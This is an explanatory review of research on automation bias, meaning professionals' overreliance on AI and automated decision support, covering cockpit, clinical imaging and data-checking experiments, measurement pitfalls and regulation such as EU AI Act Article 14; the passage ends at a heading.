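# Automation bias and the detection of errors in AI decision support by professionals

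## Automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It now matters in many other occupations because doctors, loan officers, accountants and teachers increasingly use AI recommendations to make decisions, and their employers and regulators expect them to catch the AI's mistakes.

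Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes a drug the software suggests even though the patient's chart records an allergy to it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that the software left unmarked.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. An override, a final decision that differs from the AI recommendation, can therefore be either a caught error or a case of underreliance. These terms describe what people did, not why they did it. A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI diagnosis may have skipped the check, or may have looked carefully and independently reached the same wrong answer. Only the skipped check is a clear case of automation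 bias, and much of the difficulty in measuring the bias comes from having to tell these cases apart.

Researchers have studied underreliance separately from automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) observe in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that researchers who attribute automation bias to excessive trust have, with one exception, left out the opposite tendency, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called "disuse". More recent work on "algorithm aversion" documents people who discount a system's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them.

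### The cockpit experiments

The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the founding work on automation bias with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of airline-style "glass cockpits", where screens replace dials, defined the bias as pilots' use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert display showed a warning for an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose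 a fire.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that settled whether people would have missed the same problems without automation, a question those flights left open. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events the aid was correct on 88, silent on six that needed a response, and wrong on six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

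The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (65%). Only one resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

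A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every prompt and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen also made no difference. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

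These rates probably do not carry over far to professional work. The participants were students earning course credit, and the infallible gauges made errors easier to score than in almost any other setting, since any student who followed the aid against a gauge was wrong. An X-ray or a loan file needs interpretation, and the person who interprets it can be wrong too. The study's design, in which people with and without the aid face identical events, does carry over.

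### The first review of clinical software

By the 2000s hospitals were also using programs that interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), marked suspicious spots on medical images or proposed diagnoses. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched the research on such systems and the aviation literature, keeping 74 of 13,821 papers. Most of these studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but Goddard and colleagues objected that researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

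Only four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. In three, doctors read ECGs with or without a computer interpretation, and in the fourth, nurses checked medication orders. According to Goddard's doctoral thesis, which contains the longer version of the review, participants given wrong computer advice made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions (about 54%), compared with 172 of 407 (about 42%) without the advice. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by roughly a quarter.

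The 42% is as important as the ratio. These readings were difficult, and clinicians often got them wrong without the computer's advice. Someone who saw only the aided group would have blamed the computer for all of that group's errors, though about three-quarters of them would probably have happened anyway.

A later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found that studies still rarely tested the effect statistically against a control condition. It also found the bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis that was laborious to verify. This is hard to reconcile with the older theory that the bias arises when people divide their attention among several tasks.

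### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows a wrong output without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person has attended to that evidence and follows the output anyway.

Their example of the weak form is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

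A 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured the strong form of automation bias, in which a person gives up a correct assessment for an erroneous one from the AI. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with an erroneous one 38 times, which is about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates.

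Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. This answers the objection that these pathologists were behaving sensibly, because it is rational, not biased, for an unsure expert to defer to a program with a good record. In their example, a loan officer believes, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but defers to the rating because the system has usually been right.

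The loan officer looks biased because the officer has a specific reason to distrust this score. The pathology figures do not show that the experts had any such reason. A person who defers to a generally good system will sometimes end up with a worse answer, and the number of harmful changes (38) was not far from the number of helpful ones (29). The experiment shows that experts gave up correct answers, but it is harder to say whether they were unreasonable to do so.

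Either form requires that contradicting evidence was available. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means information that someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise as contradictory with suitable effort. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument agrees with it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload makes checking unreasonable, so the concept leaves out some of the worst failures of human oversight, where the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

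### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician working alone is right in 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, the clinician is right in 95% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong.

| Correct decisions | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cases the AI gets right | 72 | 85.5 |
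| 10 cases the AI gets wrong | 8 | 3 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 88.5 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88.5%, but accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong falls from 80% to 30%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would count the AI as a success and miss the decline in the cases for which it keeps a human in the process.

The average hides the fall because it weights each group of cases by its size. If *r* is the AI's accuracy, *a* is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and *b* is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong, then overall accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, which here is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. As the AI's accuracy rises, *b* gets less weight. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same clinician would score 94.35% overall. If that clinician then stopped catching any AI errors, the score would drop only to 94.05%, a change that few audits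 would detect.

The benefit also depends on the AI remaining accurate. If the clinician's habits do not change, the aid helps only while the AI is right in more than about 77% of cases. Accuracy might fall below that at a hospital with different patients or equipment, and the clinician would then do better alone.

The example also shows underreliance, because the clinician is wrong in 4.5 of the 90 cases where the AI's advice was right. The clinician with AI scores 88.5% overall, slightly below the 90% the AI would have scored alone, and pooled studies of human-AI teams find a similar shortfall on average. The overall score doesn't separate errors of underreliance from errors of overreliance.

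Skitka's students showed this pattern in an experiment. On the 88 events where the aid was correct, aided students responded correctly to 83.0 and unaided students to 71.9. The aid improved scores over all 100 events (88.7 with it, 83.7 without), but it also made students miss about fourteen times as many of the events it failed to announce.

### What each measure has to be compared with

To show that advice did harm, a study must compare performance with AI to how well the same or comparable people do on the same cases without it. A general figure for unaided accuracy is not enough, because AI errors may cluster in hard cases. If the clinician in the example would have been right in only 30% of those ten cases without AI, the AI did no damage there.

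Researchers get the unaided figure either from a separate group or by asking each person to answer before and after seeing the advice. The before-and-after design records changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which Goddard considers the clearest measure of automation bias. It excludes errors people had already made before seeing the advice. Such changes made up 6% to 11% of cases in the four studies that recorded them. These studies also show why researchers should count changes in both directions. In Friedman and colleagues' 1999 study, clinicians gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In Westbrook and colleagues' 2005 study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases went from right to wrong. None of the four controlled for the effect, however, and asking people to commit to an answer first may make them defend it more than they would at work,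 where the advice is often on screen from the start.

A study also needs a condition in which the advice is right. For example, a warning label might cut the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow from 70% to 40%. In an experiment containing only wrong advice, the label would look very successful. But if it also cut the share of right advice they follow from 95% to 65%, it would have made them more suspicious of all advice without making them better at telling good from bad. In 100 cases with ten AI errors, they would follow three fewer wrong recommendations and 27 fewer right ones.

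The third comparison is with advice from a human. People also defer to colleagues and experts, so participants who accept wrong AI advice may be deferring to it as they would to a person's. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants saw a numeric prediction about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the experiments, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. A study without this comparison can still show that bad advice harms decisions, which may be all that matters for a patient or loan applicant. But it cannot show that people would have resisted the same advice from a person, which is the assumption behind remedies aimed specifically at trust in machines.

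### Why the measurement matters for regulation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in education and asylum, must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias in the Act. They also note that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the organisation using the system, which must assign competent overseers. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. An experiment can use a control group to estimate this, but a court reviewing one official's decision on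 one file has no such comparison. As passed in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deferring those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Skitka's training experiment gives some support to the Act's assumption that awareness reduces automation bias, but only for commission errors.

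In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical decision support software if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA explains the review condition in guidance that it issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it cited automation bias as a reason for concern about software that gives a single answer or supports urgent decisions. Because the condition concerns whether clinicians can review the basis for the advice, it does not rule out weak automation bias, in which they are able to review it but do not.

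## How professionals notice errors, and what an opaque output hides

A bank manager reviewing a junior analyst's credit memo rarely repeats the whole analysis. The manager looks for signs of error, such as an income figure that does not match the payslips, and looks harder where one turns up. Such signs, called error cues, are things a reviewer can observe that are more common when an output is wrong than when it is right. One common explanation for automation bias is that AI advice often lacks error cues. It arrives as an opaque output, meaning a score, label or text that does not show how the system reached it.

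### How much a cue is worth

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a certain cue appears in 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The cue will then appear in 60 wrong outputs and 90 right ones. An output with the cue therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 in 150), compared with 10% for outputs overall and about 5% for those without the cue (40 in 850). A feature that is equally common in right and wrong outputs doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart. If 95% of both right and wrong outputs read fluently, for example, a fluent output still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

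In general, a cue multiplies the odds of an error by its frequency in wrong outputs divided by its frequency in right ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 6, which gives 6 to 9, or 40%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the chance to 80%. Someone reviewing a colleague's work can therefore detect errors well from several mediocre cues, but would do much worse after losing most of them at once.

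A cue can also exist without helping the user. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts a psychological model of how people judge one another's personalities, which, like trustworthiness, can't be observed directly. In the adapted model, people judge a system accurately only if relevant cues are available to them and they detect those cues and weigh them correctly. For instance, a gap in a system's training data might be a relevant cue, but the developer may not disclose it, or may put it behind a link that users overlook. People also give weight to irrelevant features, such as a humanlike manner. The model concerns trust in a system as a whole, but the same conditions apply to spotting an error in a single output.

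### Cues from a colleague and from a machine

A radiologist might check a trainee's report on a chest X-ray, a bank manager might review an analyst's memo, and a teacher might second-mark essays that a colleague has graded. If an AI system replaces the trainee, the analyst and the colleague, the radiologist gets the label "pneumonia" and a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the program. The manager gets a default-risk score of 0.71, and the teacher gets a grade with a paragraph of fluent feedback.

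The analyst's memo shows its working, so the manager can see that the analyst counted a one-off bonus as salary. A score of 0.71 based on the same mistake gives no sign of it. The heat map shows a little more. If it highlights the patient's shoulder, something has gone wrong, but the program can also highlight the right patch of lung and mistake an old scar for an infection. The essay feedback seems to show the most working, and the teacher can check it against the essay. The grade is suspect if the feedback praises a counterargument that the student never made. But the grade may be wrong even if everything in the feedback is true, because the reasons a language model writes down need not be the ones that produced the grade.

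An experiment on people's explanations suggests how much access to the reasoning behind an answer can help people detect errors. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, had participants answer 15 financial questions and record their reasoning, with a bonus that depended on whether a listener then answered correctly. Other participants gave their own answer, learned a speaker's answer with or without the recording, and could then change their minds. The explanation contained a sound argument 55.8% of the time when the speaker was right and the listener wrong, and 4.7% of the time when the speaker was wrong and the listener right. If those rates held for a batch of advice in which 10% of the answers were wrong, an answer with a sound argument would have about a 1% chance of being wrong, and an answer without one about a 19% chance.

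Explanations helped listeners accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. The share who switched from a wrong answer to a right one rose from 42.8% without an explanation to 55.8% with one, while the share who gave up a right answer for a wrong one barely changed, from 23.1% to 22.9%. A 2026 version of *Explanations* reaches the same conclusion. The listeners were not professionals reviewing a file, and a bank manager might be better at recognising a bad argument about credit. Still, the result suggests that hiding the reasoning behind advice may do more to cause underreliance (rejecting right advice) than overreliance (accepting wrong advice).

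Hesitation is another cue. An unsure trainee may write "possible early infection, would welcome a second look", or pause when the radiologist asks about it. The default score provides no such cue. A score of 0.71 estimates how likely the applicant is to default, not how reliable the estimate is, and a badly mistaken estimate can have the same value. The colours on a heat map likewise show how much each area influenced the output, not how uncertain the output is.

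Hedges in fluent text help readers notice errors only if they are more common in wrong answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people judge expertise by tone, fluency and length, and Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that a language model's explanations read equally well when they are wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for visible differences between right and wrong answers from a small language model that Apple makes available to app developers. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier trained on those features scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of right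 from wrong, while the cue in the arithmetic above would score 0.75.

That model has about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and longer answers from a larger model may give a reviewer more evidence to judge by. The 15 features were also deliberately superficial. A reader who knows the subject can judge whether an answer's claims are plausible, regardless of how confident it sounds.

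Hedges can mislead readers even when they are informative. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model hedged according to its own internal uncertainty, and about 69% of its hedges were on wrong answers. With the hedges, people's acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Their acceptance of the correct answers that the model had hedged fell further, from 87% to 49%.

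Contradictions are often easier to interpret. A memo that calls an applicant's income stable on one page and lists a six-month gap on another needs a second look, and loan evaluators in one field study used contradictions as a cue. A single score cannot contradict itself, but a heat map can contradict its label, as when the label places the pneumonia in the left lung and the colour is on the right. Fluent text can also contradict itself, though a careful reader may find nothing wrong with any one answer. Agreement among repeated answers is another cue, but a reviewer who sees only one answer cannot use it. When Pandey and colleagues had the model answer the same question five times, agreement among its answers scored 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics problems. The length of a single answer was some help on the mathematics problems (0.68) but close to guesswork on the factual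 questions (0.51).

However opaque an output is, professionals can still compare it with their own reading of the case. The radiologist can look at the X-ray, the manager can read the file and the teacher can read the essay. But disagreement is weaker evidence of an error than it feels. Suppose the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, the radiologist alone is right 80% of the time, the program is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the radiologist will disagree with 80 of the program's 100 wrong outputs and 180 of its 900 right ones. Disagreement roughly triples the chance that the program is wrong, from 10% to 31%, but the program is still more likely to be right. A radiologist who overrode it at every disagreement would be right 80% of the time, the same as without the program.

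Disagreement is therefore a reason to look again, and opacity causes the most difficulty at this point. A colleague can point to the faint shadow that the radiologist missed, but a reviewer who sees only a score can't find out what it is based on. If the default score is high because of a missed payment to another lender that isn't in the manager's file, the score is correct, but the manager can't tell it from a mistake.

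Reviewers also learn the kinds of mistake a particular person makes. A teacher who knows that a colleague is generous to long essays will reread the long ones. People can learn this about software too, as did the loan officer in the previous section who knew that a system's data underrepresented gig workers. But loan officers learn slowly, because a default may take years and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that the rejection was wrong. A software update can also change which mistakes the system makes. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that laypeople's views of a system depend more on a few personal experiences with it than on large-scale testing, and a few cases are a poor guide to errors that occur once in ten or once in a hundred cases.

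### Attention and the cost of checking

Cues help only reviewers who look for them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. Other researchers had usually treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

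In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, an operator whose system is usually right has good reason to attend to something else. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator checks the system even less. When it does fail, the operator either does not look at the contradicting evidence or looks at it without taking it in. This can produce both the weak and the strong form of automation bias. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they also found that the bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

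The review found complacency when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. It found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect, since training cut commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment. Lyell and Coiera's later review showed that automation bias can occur without competing tasks, although a person with only one task can still attend to it poorly.

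Attention is limited, so it matters how long a check takes. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds the error if there is one. For a reviewer who has no cues and faces a 10% chance of error, the check is worthwhile if missing an error would be as bad as losing more than 50 minutes. With the cue from the earlier example, the threshold falls to 12.5 minutes when the cue is present and rises to about 106 when it is absent. Cues therefore help reviewers spend their time on the checks that do the most good. Visible working also makes checking quicker, because the manager can examine one doubtful step in the memo, whereas checking a bare score may mean redoing the assessment.

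The reviewer spends the time on a check, but someone else, such as the patient or the loan applicant, usually suffers most of the harm from a missed error. A reviewer with a long queue can therefore have good reasons to skip a check that the applicant would want. The effort a check takes may also affect which explanation of automation bias fits best. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations when the contradicting information was easy to reach. The group argued that vigilance and effort matter much more when the information is harder to get.

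The same reasoning suggests that rarer errors may be harder to catch. If only 10 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, the cue from the earlier example appears on 6 wrong outputs and 99 right ones, so it raises the chance of an error from 1% to just under 6%. A reviewer who followed it up every time would find nothing wrong in about 94% of cases, and might reasonably stop checking. Without any cue, the five-minute check would be worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 500 minutes. Rare errors also give reviewers few chances to learn what the system gets wrong. And if developers have already fixed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may have fewer visible signs.

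### An experiment with the evidence on screen

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what people do when the evidence needed to catch an error is in front of them. They recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement, attributed to an AI, giving a company's emissions for a particular year and category. The worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

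Each worker checked ten tables. In the first three, the AI's values were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, of which four had wrong values and three had right ones. They also varied whether workers who rejected a value had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect", and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people less likely to reject values without making them less accurate overall. That could still do harm where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is in medicine. Neither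 accuracy figure is impressive, since a worker who rejected all seven values would have scored 57%.

A week before the task, some of the workers had answered a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they had questionnaire answers from only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical workers may differ in other ways that make them better at checking tables. The sceptics' advantage also depends on the error rate. Four in every seven values were wrong, so a readiness to reject values helped far more often than it would if one in ten were wrong.

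The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because the workers were already trying hard or because £0.75 was too little to matter. Starting with three wrong values did not make people more careful afterwards, and starting with three right values did not make them less careful. This is some evidence that a few early experiences do not determine how closely people check, at least over ten screens. Workers spent about as long on the wrong values as on the right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so on average the errors did not make them look more closely.

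### Why opacity cannot be the whole explanation

Workers in Beck's study missed many errors even though the evidence was on the same screen, which suggests that opacity is not the main cause of missed errors. They missed 18% of the errors in which the AI's value had a wrong digit, which they could find by comparing two numbers. They missed about 23% of the errors in which the value came from the wrong year or category in the table, and 69% of the errors they could catch only by applying the reporting rules printed at the bottom of the screen.

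The different rates probably have different causes. Missing a wrong digit is most likely a failure of attention, while missing a rule error may be a failure of understanding, which closer attention would not fix. Lack of expertise can also lead to underreliance. In one table, the AI's value was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it. Seeing why it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

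The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so it does not show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study that did include such a comparison, in which Mosier's group simulated an engine fire in a cockpit. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Teachers in another experiment left a plainly visible error uncorrected.

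A human expert's judgement can be opaque as well. An experienced radiologist may sense that an X-ray is abnormal before being able to say why, and a veteran lender may distrust an application without being able to point to anything in the file. When such experts do give reasons, they may have thought of them afterwards. Colleagues still take these judgements seriously, largely because of the expert's record. A score can also have a record, since a bank can compare thousands of past scores with what borrowers repaid. The bank usually can't test one employee's hunches as thoroughly, so a well-tested score may deserve more deference than the veteran lender's judgement.

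However, a good record does not show which of today's cases is the exception. The manager can ask the veteran how strong the feeling is, whether anything in particular prompted it, and whether a new payslip would change it. Even vague answers give the manager more information than a score of 0.71.

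## Experiments with wrong AI suggestions in imaging and patient classification

To find out how many mistakes AI advice causes, researchers show people AI advice, some of which the researchers know is wrong. Medical images suit this method because a biopsy, a few years of follow-up or a panel of specialists can establish the correct answer beforehand.

### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system.

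The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared the radiologists' ratings of the 28 mammograms with correct suggestions to those of the 12 with wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
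| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for two or three on average, and very experienced radiologists for five or six.

These gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, right suggestions raised their score by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, right suggestions raised their score by about 50 points and wrong ones lowered it by only 10. Separating the two effects requires knowing how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without suggestions. Later experiments measured unaided performance.

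### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment always received a suggestion, so the experiment could not test for omission errors. Breast radiologists had already made such errors with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that clinics in the United States adopted CAD at scale, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit people had assumed. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), several studies found that CAD could make radiologists perform worse. For example, they missed cancers the software had not marked.

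Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked for the same effect with current software. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and gave each mark a score of up to 100. A camera tracked the readers' eyes. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the program missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

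On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the program wrongly flagged, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

In both groups, the readers called back fewer women when they had the program. They may have become less willing to recall anyone, and low scores could have encouraged this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes a normal mammogram that the program marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area on it when working alone, and only two did so with the program. But recalls fell by 32 points for the unmarked cancers and by 18 for the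 false alarms, so a general reluctance probably does not explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The readers also always worked without the program first, so the program's effect cannot be separated from the effect of reading the cases a second time.

Pesapane takes the eye-tracking results as proof that the readers searched less. On the missed cancers, their eyes paused on 0.44 spots per second with the program and 0.47 without it. Readers took about 25 to 34 seconds per case, so the difference is roughly one pause per case. That seems too little to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. The readers may have looked at many of these tumours and judged them harmless because the program had not marked them, which would be closer to the strong form of automation bias than the weak one.

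In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) found that 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women distinguished cancers from normal cases better with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they also spent more time looking at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the flags are right, but it leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

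### The same cases with and without wrong advice

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) in Sweden measured unaided performance in a much larger group of 259 family doctors, trainees and medical students. The participants first saw 21 photographs of children's eardrums and had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, as having fluid behind it, or as acutely infected, a diagnosis that often leads to antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

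Correct advice raised accuracy from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs, and wrong advice lowered it from 41% to 25% on the other three. Comparing only the 83% with the 25%, as in Dratsch's experiment, would give a gap of 58 points. But 26 of those points existed before anyone saw the advice, because the three photographs were harder. The advice accounted for the other 32 points, 16 in each direction. Harder cases may also explain part of the 60-point gap among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists.

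Hedman and colleagues also counted individual changes of diagnosis. Participants had the right diagnosis before seeing wrong AI advice on 322 occasions, and they abandoned it on 174 (54%). People change some answers on a second look anyway. On 455 occasions both the participant and the AI were wrong, and the participant still switched to the right diagnosis on 44 (10%). This much lower rate is a rough guide to how often answers changed for reasons other than the advice.

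If such advice raises accuracy by 16 points when it is right and lowers it by 16 when it is wrong, it improves overall accuracy whenever it is right more than half the time. The paper's count of individual decisions implies that correct advice raised accuracy to 78% rather than 83%, so the AI would need to be right about 61% of the time to help overall. The fictitious AI was right 86% of the time, so it helped overall on either calculation.

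Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested the effect of false alarms from a commercial program that detects aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the program for half the scans and worked alone on the rest, which avoids the order problem in Taib's study. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in an artery. The radiologists rated those spots "certainly" free of an aneurysm 56 times out of 90 when working alone, and 40 times with the program's marks on screen.

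*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on bone X-rays, found that wrong advice did much less damage. Each of 94 student and qualified radiographers received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They judged whether the images showed an abnormality, answered again after seeing the AI's heat map, and answered a third time after seeing its yes-or-no verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

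When the AI was right, participants' accuracy was 49% at first, did not change after the heat map, and rose to 63% after the verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62% to 59% after the heat map and to 58% after the verdict. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, the heat map alone lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, and the verdict then raised it to 70%.

The participants may have resisted the AI's wrong answers because they had just committed to their own. They may also have noticed that the AI performed poorly, since their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Working alone, they did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so its mistakes were not concentrated in cases that people found hard. Hedman's participants, by contrast, found the three misdiagnosed eardrums especially difficult.

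| Study | Cases with AI errors | Result on cases with AI errors | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers | 71% | 39% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 | Correct diagnoses | 41% | 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | "Certainly no aneurysm" ratings | 62% | 44% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | Correct answers | 62% | 58% |

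### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

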